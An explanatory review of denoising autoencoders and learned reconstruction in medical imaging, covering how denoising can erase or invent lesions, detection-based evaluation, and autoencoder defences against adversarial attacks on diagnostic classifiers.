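A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, is trained in the same way but on many noise levels, from barely visible grain to noise that hides the image completely. The network usually predicts the noise, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) shows that the best prediction, divided by −σ, equals the gradient in Tweedie's formula. To create an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. This can take hundreds or thousands of passes through the network, whereas a DAE needs one, but it produces one plausible image rather than a blurred average of many. Some defences against adversarial attack now use diffusion models to clean images before classification.

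### What a low training error does and does not guarantee

A well-trained DAE has a low average error on images that resemble its training images and have the same kind and amount of noise. On other images its error can be much higher. In the single-pixel example, a DAE trained with noise of standard deviation 10 moves every value halfway to 100. The table shows its average squared error when the noise in the scan differs from the training noise.

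| Noise in the scan (standard deviation) | No denoising | DAE trained at 10 | Best denoiser for that noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 400 | 125 | 80 |

At a noise level of 20, this DAE still helps but removes too little. It makes a clean scan worse because it corrects for noise that isn't there. Milanfar and Delbracio write that an ideal denoiser leaves a noise-free image unchanged, but that most practical denoisers are not ideal. A designer can reduce the problem by training on a range of noise levels, or by giving the network the noise level as an extra input.

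The training set also limits what a DAE can restore. Milanfar and Delbracio show that if the training images were the only possible clean images, the best denoiser would output a weighted average of them, with the most weight on the image closest to y. For images of 50,176 pixels and noise of standard deviation 10, the closest image would get nearly all the weight. If one training image's mean squared difference from y were smaller than another's by just one squared grey level, its weight would be about e^251 times as large. A network that reduced its training loss as far as mathematically possible would therefore replace a new patient's scan with another patient's scan from the training set. Real networks generally do not go that far, probably in part because their shared filters make whole images hard to memorise. But they have little information about anatomy or disease that was rare in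 training. Lai and colleagues warn that estimates of the gradient can be inaccurate where training images are sparse.

Nor does a low average error make a DAE stable, in the sense that a small change to its input always causes a small change to its output. Training does push in that direction. Alain and Bengio show that with little noise the DAE loss is approximately

E[‖r(x) − x‖² + σ² ‖∂r/∂x‖²]

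The first term is the loss of a plain autoencoder. The second penalises sensitivity by summing the squares of how much each output pixel changes when each input pixel changes, averaged over the training images. This total covers all directions of change, so high sensitivity in one direction can add little to it. For a 224-by-224 image, a network that copies its input has a total of 50,176. If the network also magnified changes in one direction tenfold, the total would rise by 99, or 0.2%. Random noise rarely points in that direction, so the flaw would hardly affect the training loss, but an attacker could look for it.

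Even a perfect denoiser is somewhat unstable. In the earlier example, a pixel's clean value is either 100 or 200. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20, the best output for an observed value of 150 is 150. For an observed value of 151, the probability that the clean value is 200 rises to 56%, and the best output is about 156. A change of one grey level in the input therefore changes the output by about six. More training would not remove this instability, because the output that minimises the average squared error changes this fast when the two clean values are about equally likely.

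## Cleaning medical images with autoencoders, and what can be lost

Denoising autoencoders reliably make noisy medical images look cleaner, but the evidence that they help anyone find disease is much weaker. They can also remove signs of disease along with the noise.

### Small images and artificial noise

Gondara (2016), in *Medical image denoising using convolutional denoising autoencoders*, tested whether a convolutional DAE could learn from the few hundred images that a medical collection typically contains. Gondara shrank a set of 322 mammograms and a set of 400 dental X-rays to 64 by 64 pixels, added artificial noise, and trained a small network on 300 images from each set, using a laptop without a graphics processor. The remaining 22 mammograms and 100 dental X-rays served as the test set.

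Gondara scored the results with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images x and y. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the usual formula is

SSIM = [2μₓμᵧ / (μₓ² + μᵧ²)] × [2σₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²)] × [σₓᵧ / (σₓσᵧ)]

Here μ is an image's mean brightness, σ is its standard deviation and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two images. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares contrast. The third is the correlation between the images, which is high when they are bright and dark in the same places. Identical images score 1. Software usually calculates SSIM in small windows and averages the results.

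| Average SSIM | Mammograms | Dental X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy images | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Median filter | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| DAE | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, did nearly as well on the dental X-rays. The DAE's advantage grew with the noise. Under the heaviest noise, the corrupted images scored 0.01, the median filter 0.03 and the DAE 0.39. Gondara concluded that a simple network can restore images in which people cannot tell signal from noise by eye. But when so little of the patient's image survives, much of what a denoiser restores is based on how X-rays generally look.

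Gondara also combined the two sets, which raised the score from 0.89 to 0.90. The paper gives 721 training images and 100 test images for this experiment, but the two sets together contain only 722 images. Unless one of the numbers is a misprint, nearly all the test images were also training images.

The small size of the images limits how far the main result applies to patients. Each pixel of a shrunken mammogram stands for 256 pixels of the original. A speck of calcium, which can be an early sign of breast cancer, might be four pixels wide and 32 grey levels brighter than its surroundings. If the shrinking averages pixels, the speck is only two levels brighter afterward, before any noise or denoising. The noise was also easier to remove than a scanner's, because the network was trained and tested on the same artificial kind. Even Gondara's Poisson noise, the type that photons produce, had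 a fixed average, whereas in a real X-ray the average depends on how many photons get through each part of the body.

In *Deep Learning Architectures for Medical Image Denoising*, Rahman, Afjal and Al Mamun (2025) compared Gondara's design, which they call CNN-DAE, with two newer networks. The first is the denoiser from CADTra, a system for diagnosing pneumonia. The second, DCMIEDNet, is a chest X-ray denoiser with two parallel branches and 20 times as many parameters as CNN-DAE. They trained all three on brain MRI scans of 224 by 224 pixels with added Gaussian noise. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the mean squared error in decibels. Higher is better, and an increase of three decibels means about half the mean squared error.

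| Noise level | Noisy images | CNN-DAE | CADTra | DCMIEDNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 19.3 | 30.0 | 31.9 | 32.9 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 28.6 | 29.2 | 30.9 |
| 25 | 14.1 | 26.6 | 27.7 | 27.1 |

All three networks cut the error at least tenfold, and the choice between them mattered much less. Their ranking also depends on the measure. At the middle noise level, DCMIEDNet had the best PSNR but the worst SSIM (0.796), while the old CNN-DAE had the best SSIM (0.817).

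Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single dataset and that real MRI noise is not Gaussian. Training a network on noise that averages to zero does not teach it to correct the false brightness of dark tissue in magnitude images. The scans came from a collection of brain tumour images, but the researchers did not measure whether the tumours were still visible after denoising.

Neither SSIM nor PSNR would reveal the loss of a small tumour. Suppose a denoiser restores a 64-by-64 image perfectly except that it erases a 2-by-2-pixel lesion. If the software calculates SSIM in 7-by-7-pixel windows, the lesion touches 64 of the 3,364 windows. Even if the score in each of those fell to 0.5, the average across all windows would still be 0.99.

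### How a lesion disappears

A denoiser can erase a lesion without any fault in its training. Suppose a patch of tissue has a brightness of 100 if it is normal and 110 if it contains a lesion. One patch in 100 contains a lesion, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. If the patch is a single pixel and the scanner reads 110, that reading is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to come from a lesion as from normal tissue. But normal patches are 99 times as common, so the probability of a lesion is only 7.4/(7.4 + 99), or about 7%. Weighting the two clean values by their probabilities gives the best denoiser's output:

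0.93 × 100 + 0.07 × 110 ≈ 100.7

The lesion stood out by 10 grey levels before denoising and stands out by less than one afterwards.

A larger lesion provides more evidence. If it covers four pixels with independent noise and their readings average 110, the factor of 7.4 is raised to the fourth power, which gives about 2,980. The probability of a lesion rises to 97%, and the denoiser restores the patch to 109.7. The table gives the restored values for other lesion sizes and for a rarer lesion, all with readings that average 110.

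| Pixels in the patch | Lesion in 1 of 100 patches | Lesion in 1 of 1,000 patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100.7 | 100.1 |
| 2 | 103.6 | 100.5 |
| 3 | 108.0 | 102.9 |
| 4 | 109.7 | 107.5 |

Denoising therefore distorts small, rare findings most. A lower radiation dose makes this worse. Halving the dose doubles the noise variance, which in this example has the same effect as halving the number of pixels, so the common four-pixel lesion has a denoised value of 103.6 instead of 109.7.

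Denoising leaves a trace of the single-pixel lesion. A reading of 105 would come out at 100.1, and a reading of 110 would still come out brighter. A computer that kept the decimals could in principle fully reverse the change, but a radiologist looking at a screen with 256 grey levels could not see the difference.

### Testing detection instead of appearance

Whether denoising helps depends on the person or program reading the image. Processing an image cannot add information about whether disease is present, a result known as the data processing inequality. A perfect reader already uses all the information in the noisy image, so denoising cannot help and may hurt. Denoising might help an imperfect reader, such as a person, because noise may distract them more than it would a perfect reader.

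Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising*, measured how denoising affects detection in simulated nuclear medicine images, which map a radioactive tracer in the body. Half the images contained a faint blob at a known position on a random, lumpy background. They trained denoisers with between 3 and 13 layers, then had several model observers (computer programs that stand in for human readers) look for the blob in the noisy and the denoised images. They scored each observer by its AUC for telling images with the blob from images without it, where guessing gives 0.5.

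The denoised images looked far better, with SSIM rising from 0.37 to 0.94 with the shallowest denoiser and to 0.95 with the deepest. Yet in the main comparison every observer performed worse on the denoised images than on the noisy ones, and for the observers that made the fullest use of the image's statistics, the drop grew as the denoiser got deeper. Performance fell most for small blobs and hardly at all for the largest. Li and colleagues explain that squared error counts every pixel equally, so a large blob influences training more than a small one. The blob appeared in half of their denoisers' training images. Most diseases are much rarer than that in a training set, so the drop in performance could well be greater in practice.

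They also traced where the information was lost, using a simpler denoiser made only of linear layers. A 15-layer version reduced one observer's AUC from 0.638 to 0.616. The AUC stayed at 0.638 through the intermediate layers, so these layers preserved the information about the blob. It fell only at the last layer, which combines 32 internal maps into a single image.

The one exception to the general decline was that a shallow denoiser improved detection when the observer was a shallow neural network, too simple to make full use of the noisy image. Denoising could similarly help a weak diagnostic classifier but harm a strong one.

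Yu, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods*, ran a more realistic test with 4,800 simulated patients. They used heart SPECT, a scan that shows how much of a radioactive tracer reaches each part of the heart muscle. Perfusion defects, which are areas with poor blood supply, appear dark. They simulated scans at 5% to 20% of the normal dose and trained a separate denoiser for each combination of four doses and four kinds of defect. Earlier studies had checked their type of model observer against human readers on this task.

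Denoising significantly improved SSIM and pixel error for every dose and defect, but it did not significantly change the AUC for any of them. The reason is visible in a simplified version of the formula for the observer's performance:

signal-to-noise ratio = (average difference between defect and no defect) / (standard deviation of the noise)

The denoiser reduced both the noise and the difference, so the ratio did not improve. In sample images at 20% of the normal dose, it removed defects that were visible before denoising and created false ones in healthy hearts. Yu and colleagues stress that they tested only one common design and do not conclude that neural denoisers are ineffective in general. One response is to train the denoiser for detection as well as appearance, and *A task-specific deep-learning-based denoising approach for myocardial perfusion SPECT* (2023) proposes a method built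 for this task.

### Radiation dose and human readers

The best reason to denoise CT scans is to use less radiation. Cancer patients have repeated scans, and their total dose can exceed 100 millisieverts, according to *Impact of a deep-learning image reconstruction algorithm on image quality*. Major manufacturers now sell scanners that use neural networks to reconstruct images from raw measurements. These networks do more than a DAE, which starts from a finished image, but both learn to produce high-quality images from poorer data.

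Radiologists generally like the results. In *Improving visibility of small anatomical details*, five radiologists rated scans of a model chest and a dried human lung at six low doses, and generally scored deep learning reconstruction higher than two older methods. Sender, Böttcher and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep-learning based image reconstruction enables reduced dose CT pulmonary angiography* that reduced-dose scans of the lung arteries had image quality no worse than the standard.

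There is also some evidence of better detection. In *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection*, one of two readers found significantly more liver tumours with deep learning reconstruction than with an older algorithm, and both readers found more in ten patients.

In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested the same software at reduced doses. They scanned 44 patients with known liver metastases three times in one session, once at the standard dose and once each at averages of 54% and 36% of it. Two radiologists searched the images for lesions without knowing the dose or the software. The table gives the results for the 233 lesions of 10 millimetres or less. Hounsfield units are the brightness scale of CT.

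| Dose and software | Noise in the liver (Hounsfield units) | Small lesions found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose, older software | 11.2 | 185 (79%) |
| 54% dose, deep learning | 8.1 | 128 (55%) |
| 36% dose, deep learning | 8.8 | 105 (45%) |

The denoised low-dose scans were less noisy than the standard ones, but the radiologists missed far more small lesions in them. For lesions between 10 and 20 millimetres, detection fell only from 90% to 86% at the middle dose, which could be chance. At each dose, the radiologists found about as many lesions with the denoising software as without it, so the software itself did no measurable harm. Part of the loss may also have come from taking the low-dose scans slightly later, when the injected contrast agent had begun to fade from the liver.

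A Chinese study had a more favourable result. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI-Powered Image Reconstruction Facilitate Lower Radiation Dosing*, readers found 97.1% of liver metastases at the standard dose and 97.8% or 95.9%, depending on the image setting, at a 45% lower dose with deep learning reconstruction. That study also used dual-energy CT, which scans at two X-ray energies and can increase the contrast of a lesion, so the software may not be the only reason for the result. The high detection rate on the standard scans also suggests that the lesions were easier to detect than those in Njølstad and colleagues' study, where readers missed a fifth of the small ones.

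These studies suggest that denoising a scan taken at the usual dose is fairly safe for human readers and sometimes helps them. Halving the dose because the denoised image still looks good is riskier, at least when the doctor is looking for small, low-contrast lesions.

### A neural network in place of the reader

Comparing many scanner settings takes thousands of readings, so researchers use model observers, which are programs that imitate human readers. Some of these are now neural networks, which have weaknesses of their own. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked one such network, a U-Net meant to help hospitals choose a suitable CT dose. It looks for faint discs, 3 to 7 millimetres wide, in scans of a plastic test object. For each image it gives a position and a confidence score from 0 (no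 disc) to 3 (certainly a disc).

With full access to the network, single-step FGSM changed the confidence score in up to 75% of images. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, succeeded against the score in 52% of images and against the position in 55%. Any move between the four scores counted as a success, including one from "probably" to "certainly". The FGSM changes ranged up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 grey levels. Balli and colleagues describe these changes as imperceptible, but the specialists in Shi and colleagues' experiment spotted most changes of only two levels. Grainy CT scans may hide more.

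Training the network on attacked images reduced the Carlini–Wagner success rate against its score to 7%, with no measurable loss in its ability to find the discs. FGSM still succeeded about 60% of the time when larger changes to the image were allowed. Nobody has an obvious motive to attack a plastic test object, but the experiment shows that very small changes can alter the network's score. A new denoiser might also alter it by changing texture in a way that a radiologist would ignore, and a hospital could then choose the wrong dose.

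### Invented structure

Restoration networks can add anatomy as well as remove it, and researchers call both errors hallucinations. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces two examples from earlier work: a brain scan in which the network added a fold and a knee scan in which it removed the evidence of a torn meniscus. *CHEM* (2025) points out that there is still no consensus on how to detect and measure such errors.

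*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test developed at the US Food and Drug Administration. The test compares small patches of the restored image with the same patches in a fully sampled reference, measuring how well they agree at each level of detail, from broad shapes to fine texture. It flags a patch if the agreement breaks down at too coarse a level. The researchers set that limit using errors already identified by experts or from imaging theory.

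The researchers applied the test to four brain MRI scans, keeping only a third of the data and restoring the images with a U-Net. The SSIM was 0.025 below that of a nearly complete scan, but the test flagged 43 of 196 patches, against 2 for the nearly complete scan. A medical officer who reviewed the flagged patches with the researchers found something wrong in almost all of them, such as thickened grey matter or a missing groove. The U-Net seems to have been trained on adults' scans and then used on children's, which may have raised the number of flagged patches. It still did better than standard reconstruction from the same data, which had 60 flagged patches. But standard reconstruction from half the data had only 22, so in this test a longer scan reduced the number of flagged patches more than the U-Net did.

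A network that sharpened low-resolution CT images turned one loop of bowel into two. In another image it made fat look like air, which is a serious error because radiologists look for small amounts of air where none should be. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that their test misses some errors. The test also needs a full-quality reference, so it can assess a product before sale but cannot check the images of a patient who has had only the fast or low-dose scan.

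### Is learned reconstruction unstable?

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, looked for small changes that would cause such errors. Let x be the true image, A the scanner's measurement process and f the network that turns measurements into an image. They searched for a small change r to the image that makes

‖f(Ax + Ar) − f(Ax)‖

as large as possible. This resembles an attack on a classifier, except that the goal is a distorted image instead of a wrong label.

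The researchers tested six networks that reconstruct MRI and CT images. For several of them, almost invisible changes to the original image produced severe distortions in the reconstruction. The smaller distortions were more worrying because they looked like plausible anatomy, and a doctor might not have dismissed them. In one test, a small heart symbol added to a brain image gradually disappeared. The same changes did not affect older methods based on compressed sensing, which reconstruct an image from few measurements by assuming it has a simple structure. Three networks also produced worse images when they received more data than in training. One CT network lost every added letter and symbol, but it had trained only on pictures of ellipses, so its failure is weak evidence about networks trained on images of patients.

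Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, disputed the general conclusion. They objected that Antun and colleagues had computed worst-case changes only for the networks and then tested the older methods with those same changes. Genzel and colleagues computed worst-case changes for both the networks and the classical method. They trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total-variation minimisation, a classical method with a mathematical guarantee of stability. In every setting, including real MRI data, they found the networks at least as robust as the classical method.

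Genzel and colleagues also suggested that the earlier networks failed because they were trained on measurements without noise. Adding fresh random noise to the measurements during training, much as one corrupts a DAE's input, made their own networks considerably more stable. Training without noise cannot explain all of the earlier failures, because AUTOMAP, one of the unstable networks, was trained on noisy measurements. They do not claim that every network is stable, and their main measure was the error over the whole image, which can stay low even when a small lesion disappears.

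*The troublesome kernel* (2020), a theoretical follow-up to Antun and colleagues' work, helps explain why both groups could be right. The kernel is the set of changes to an image that leave the scanner's measurements exactly the same. Suppose two brain images, one with a small lesion and one without, are 100 units apart, but their measurements are only 1 unit apart because the lesion lies almost entirely in the kernel. A method that reconstructs both images correctly has to change its output by 100 units when its input changes by 1. Just 1 unit of noise, or an attack of that size, could then add or delete the lesion. A method that barely responds to the difference is stable, but it reconstructs at least one of the two images incorrectly.

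## Autoencoders as a defence for diagnostic classifiers

An autoencoder can protect a diagnostic classifier by cleaning each image before classification, sharing layers with the classifier, or helping to detect altered images. In tests on medical images, these defences have usually restored some of the accuracy lost to an attack. However, most of these tests used static attacks, and several did not measure the defence's effect on the diagnosis of clean images.

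### A filter in front of the classifier

In the simplest design, an autoencoder r receives the image and passes its output to an unchanged classifier f. For an attacked image x′, the diagnosis is f(r(x′)) instead of f(x′). The designer can train r on images with random noise or on images attacked with FGSM or PGD. The usual loss is a pixel loss such as ‖r(x′) − x‖², where x is the clean image. Because the classifier stays the same, a hospital could in principle add the autoencoder to a product that it cannot retrain.

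The filter also alters clean images, which make up nearly all the images a hospital processes. Suppose it raises accuracy on attacked images from 10% to 80% but lowers accuracy on clean images from 90% to 86%. If a is the share of images that attackers have altered, overall accuracy gains 70a percentage points from attacked images and loses 4(1 − a) from clean ones. The filter therefore prevents more wrong diagnoses than it causes only if a is above 4/74, or about 5%.

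### Pixel loss and logit loss

A denoiser can have a low pixel loss and still fail to protect the classifier. Kansal and colleagues compared three ways of training a denoiser for chest X-rays. Their denoiser resembled a U-Net with skip connections and predicted the correction to the image. They trained it on adversarial images generated with FGSM and PGD against their VGG-19 surrogate, with perturbation budgets between 0.8 and 8, apparently in grey levels.

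The first version minimised the pixel loss. The second minimised the logit loss

‖f(r(x′)) − f(x)‖

where f(x) stands for the three logits that VGG-19 produces for the image x. This loss is low when the cleaned image gets nearly the same logits as the original, even if the two look different. The third version minimised the sum of the two losses. Liao and colleagues had proposed this way of guiding a denoiser in 2018.

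Kansal and colleagues then placed each denoiser in front of VGG-19 and in front of COVID-Net. They had computed the attack on VGG-19 in both cases, so it was a transfer attack against COVID-Net.

| | VGG-19 | COVID-Net |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images, no denoiser | 91% | 87% |
| Attacked images, no denoiser | 8% | 64% |
| Attacked images, pixel loss | 8% | 64% |
| Attacked images, logit loss | 82% | 33% |
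| Attacked images, both losses | 76% | 38% |

The pixel-loss denoiser made no difference to either classifier. Kansal and colleagues explain that the perturbation is too small for a pixel loss to train the denoiser effectively. The pixel loss also does not reflect how much each error affects the classifier. In the earlier weighted-sum example, changes that all push the score the same way shift it 224 times as far as random changes of the same size. If a denoiser left behind errors of the first kind instead of the second, the logit loss would be 224 times as large, but the pixel loss would be the same.

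The logit loss has the opposite weakness, because it does not penalise changes that leave the output of the training classifier the same. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, both with the value 0.5. Classifier A adds the two values and classifier B subtracts the second from the first, so A's score is 1 and B's is 0. An attack on A lowers both pixels to 0.48, which reduces A's score to 0.96 and leaves B's at 0. A denoiser trained on A's logit loss could restore both pixels to 0.5, but it could also output 0.7 and 0.3. Both outputs return A's score to 1, so both have a logit loss of zero. But the second output changes B's score to 0.4, although the attack had not affected B.

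Something similar probably happened to COVID-Net. The logit loss constrained only three numbers per X-ray, and the denoiser's output looked clearly different from the original. Adding the pixel loss made the output look better, but COVID-Net's accuracy rose only to 38%.

The errors were also of the most dangerous kind. Kansal and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with precision (the share of images assigned to a category that really belong to it). With the logit-loss denoiser, COVID-Net's F1 score was 0.00 for COVID-19, 0.00 for pneumonia and 0.50 for no disease, so it recognised practically none of the diseased patients. These are the scores of a classifier that labels every X-ray "no disease" when the three categories are equally common. Its accuracy would be 1/3, its precision for "no disease" 1/3 and its sensitivity for that category 1, which gives

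F1 = 2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.50

With both losses, the F1 score for COVID-19 rose to 0.52, but the score for no disease fell to 0.02.

Kansal and colleagues call the 82% a "white-box" result, but by this they mean that they trained the denoiser on the same classifier it protects. The attacker in the test knew VGG-19 and ignored the denoiser, so 82% is the accuracy under a static attack. They don't report accuracy on clean images with the denoiser in place, so any loss of accuracy in ordinary use is unknown.

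A hospital would therefore need a denoiser trained with its own classifier. Training with the logit loss requires the classifier's gradients, which the manufacturer may not share. This makes a separate filter much less convenient.

### A plain autoencoder for childhood pneumonia

Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, tested an autoencoder as a filter on chest X-rays of children aged one to five. Three classifiers sorted the X-rays into bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and normal. The researchers trained the autoencoder on 3,000 clean X-rays, using each one as both input and target, with mean squared error as the loss. This makes it a plain autoencoder, although they describe its task as denoising.

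This network has no real bottleneck to stop it from copying the perturbation, because its inner representation has 100,352 values (56 × 56 × 32), twice the 50,176 pixels of the input.

The autoencoder still reproduced the X-rays poorly, with a final loss of 0.0173 on validation images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical error was √0.0173, or about 0.13, which is 34 grey levels. Four of the five perturbation budgets in the study allowed changes of no more than 26 levels, so the autoencoder probably altered the X-rays more than the attack did in most of the tests.

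The table gives the range of accuracies across FGSM and PGD at all five budgets. The "stacked" classifier combines two networks, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet169.

| Classifier | Clean images | Attacked images | Attacked images after the autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | 84% | 31–38% | 42–49% |
| VGG-16 | 86% | 30–37% | 41–46% |
| Stacked | 82.6% | 28–37% | 31–46% |

Ashraf and colleagues report improvements of up to 16 percentage points and describe the performance as satisfactory. But even in the best case the system misclassified half of the X-rays, and guessing among three equally common categories would give 33% accuracy. In one test the autoencoder reduced the stacked classifier's accuracy from 37% to 33%. Ashraf and colleagues also state that PGD lowered VGG-16's accuracy by up to 67%, but the corresponding row of their results shows a drop of 53 points, from 86% to 33%.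 The 67% is the share of attacked images that VGG-16 misclassified.

A more serious problem is that Ashraf and colleagues' figures for recall (sensitivity) contradict their figures for accuracy. They average recall across categories, weighted by the number of images in each. This average must equal accuracy, because both are the share of all images that the classifier gets right. Yet the paper lists recalls of 0.38, 0.33 and 0.35 for classifiers with clean accuracies of 84%, 86% and 82.6%. Recall was about the same under attack as on clean images, so by this measure the attacks did almost no harm. Accuracy also hardly changed with the budget, although the largest budget was 400 times the smallest.

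The researchers' software may have matched predictions to the wrong labels, which would produce scores of about a third with or without an attack. Whatever the cause, the study is weak evidence about autoencoders. The researchers also made the attacked images without taking the autoencoder into account, and they do not report how accurately the classifiers read clean images after the autoencoder has processed them.

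### Protecting the diagnosis of clean images

A separate filter can cause errors. In *Improving Robustness of Medical Image Diagnosis with Denoising Convolutional Neural Networks*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2019) point out that the filter may change fine details in normal regions of an image. These changes act as new noise, which the classifier's layers can amplify into a wrong diagnosis. They observed this in their experiments.

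Their solution was to build the autoencoder into the classifier. The classifier's early and middle layers also serve as the encoder, and during training a decoder tries to reconstruct the image from their output. For each clean image x, the researchers made a noisy copy x′ by adding a random number within a fixed range to every pixel. They then minimised a loss with three parts:

L = L_c + λₙLₙ + λₐLₐ

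L_c is the cross-entropy loss for the diagnosis, on both clean and noisy images. Lₙ, the neighbour loss, measures the distance between the features of x and x′ after the last convolutional layer. Lₐ, the reconstruction error, compares the decoder's output for both x and x′ with the clean image x. The weights λₙ and λₐ control how much Lₙ and Lₐ contribute to the total loss. After training, the classifier diagnoses the original image directly, and the decoder is no longer used.

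Xue and colleagues tested the design on skin images in four categories and chest X-rays in three. On the skin images, each added term significantly improved accuracy under attack, and the two together worked best. Results on the X-rays were similar. Robustness improved further when the researchers combined the design with a separate filter, such as the kind that Kansal and colleagues later tested.

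The design reduces the risk to clean images but does not remove it. Accuracy on clean skin images fell when λₙ was 10 or λₐ was 100, so the researchers compromised on λₙ = 1 and λₐ = 10. They mostly tested transfer attacks computed on ResNet-18, and these attacks did not target the defended network. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training on random noise alone gave little or no protection. The better result here may come from the two added terms, the easier attack, or both.

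Abd El-Aziz, El-Khoribi and Khalifa (2024), in *RDMAA*, also used an encoder inside the classifier, but they first trained the autoencoder to reconstruct a mixture of clean and attacked images. They then copied the encoder's parameters into the first six layers of a classifier and trained the classifier to diagnose cancer. The classifier receives the original image, with no filter altering it beforehand. The table gives accuracy on three kinds of image.

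| | Lung nodules | Leukaemia cells | Brain tumours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier, clean images | 90% | 86% | 95% |
| Original classifier, FGSM | 35% | 36% | 70% |
| New classifier, FGSM | 88% | 89% | 93% |
| Original classifier, PGD | 40% | 66% | 77% |
| New classifier, PGD | 83% | 87% | 93% |

These improvements look much larger than those of Ashraf and colleagues, but the test was easier than the label "white-box" suggests. Abd El-Aziz and colleagues computed the attacks on the original classifiers, then tested the new ones on the same images. The new classifiers had different parameters, so for them these were transfer attacks. On leukaemia cells, the new classifier did better on attacked images than the original had on clean ones, so the attack may have hardly affected it. A classifier retrained from a different random start, without the autoencoder, might also have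 resisted the old attacks. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the autoencoder.

A Siamese denoiser offers another way to protect clean images while keeping the filter separate. A Siamese network processes two inputs with two copies of the same network, which share all their parameters, and its loss compares the two outputs. In a denoiser, the natural pair is a clean image x and a noisy copy y. A loss such as

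‖r(y) − x‖² + ‖r(x) − r(y)‖²

would then train the network to remove noise and also to give the classifier nearly the same image whether or not noise was present. An ordinary DAE loss has only the first term, so it says nothing directly about how the network should treat a clean input.

In *Siamese Denoising Autoencoders for Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Medical Image Analysis*, Shim and Jo (2025) designed a Siamese denoiser to counter the loss of accuracy that denoising causes. They tested it on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans, and retinal and skin images. The classifiers were more accurate with it than with no defence or with earlier denoising defences.

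Shim and Jo used six attacks, a wider range than most studies of this kind. Besides FGSM and PGD, they included SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that researchers use as a standard minimum test. But even AutoAttack is static if it is run on the classifier alone.

### Removing a single altered pixel

Unlike FGSM and PGD, a one-pixel attack changes just one pixel, often by a large amount. In *Adversarial Defense for Medical Images*, Tsai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder to remove impulse noise, which resembles this attack because it gives scattered pixels extreme values. They tested the autoencoder on one-pixel attacks against images of skin, tissue samples, the retina and the chest, and report that it performed well on all four.

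They judged success by image quality, however, which is a poor guide to whether the defence worked. If an attacker changes one pixel of a 64-by-64 greyscale image from black to white, the mean squared error is 255²/4,096, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio is

10 log₁₀(4,096) ≈ 36 decibels

The attacked image therefore already scores higher than the best denoised brain scan in Rahman and colleagues' comparison, which scored 32.9. A filter that removed the altered pixel but slightly blurred the rest of the image could restore the correct diagnosis and still lower the score. Image quality also does not show whether the classifier still classifies clean images correctly.

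A single extreme pixel is also fairly easy to remove, usually with a median filter, because one outlier hardly affects a median. Tsai and colleagues made the attacked images before running the denoisers on them, so the attack did not target the denoisers. They acknowledge that their results may not extend to attacks such as PGD or AutoAttack, which alter many pixels at once.

### Reconstruction error as an alarm

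An autoencoder can also detect an attack without cleaning the image. If it has trained only on clean scans, it should reproduce similar scans well and unusual ones badly. The system compares each image x with its reconstruction r(x) and raises an alarm if the distance between them exceeds a threshold. If there is no alarm, the classifier receives the original image, so the autoencoder cannot blur it or erase a lesion. The drawback is false alarms on clean images, which somebody has to check.

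Alatalo, Sipola and Kokkonen (2022), in *Detecting One-Pixel Attacks Using Variational Autoencoders*, built such an alarm for a classifier that looks for dividing cells in breast cancer slides. Their autoencoder compresses the 12,288 values of each 64-by-64 colour image into a 500-dimensional representation. It is a variational autoencoder, so the encoder outputs a probability distribution and the decoder receives a random sample from it. The loss is the mean squared reconstruction error plus a small penalty that keeps these distributions close to a standard bell curve.

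To turn the reconstruction into an alarm score, they used the distance

D = (Σ |xᵢ − r(x)ᵢ|⁷)^(1/7)

The seventh power makes one large error count far more than many small ones. Suppose the reconstruction is normally off by 0.02 at each of the 12,288 values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attack raises one of these errors to 0.8. The Euclidean distance rises by only 6%, from 2.22 to 2.36. With the seventh power, the score rises tenfold, from 0.077 to 0.80.

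The alarm caught 7,993 of 8,484 attacked images, including all 322 that had changed the classifier's diagnosis. The method worked so well because the reconstructions never reproduced the altered pixel. It would probably work less well against PGD. In the example above, changing every pixel by four grey levels could raise the score to 0.14 at most, which would be much harder to tell from the score of a clean slide with a lot of fine detail.

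Alatalo and colleagues chose the threshold to balance missed attacks against false alarms, and they show one clean slide that was falsely flagged. The one-pixel attacks came from their earlier work against the classifier alone, so none were designed to avoid detection.

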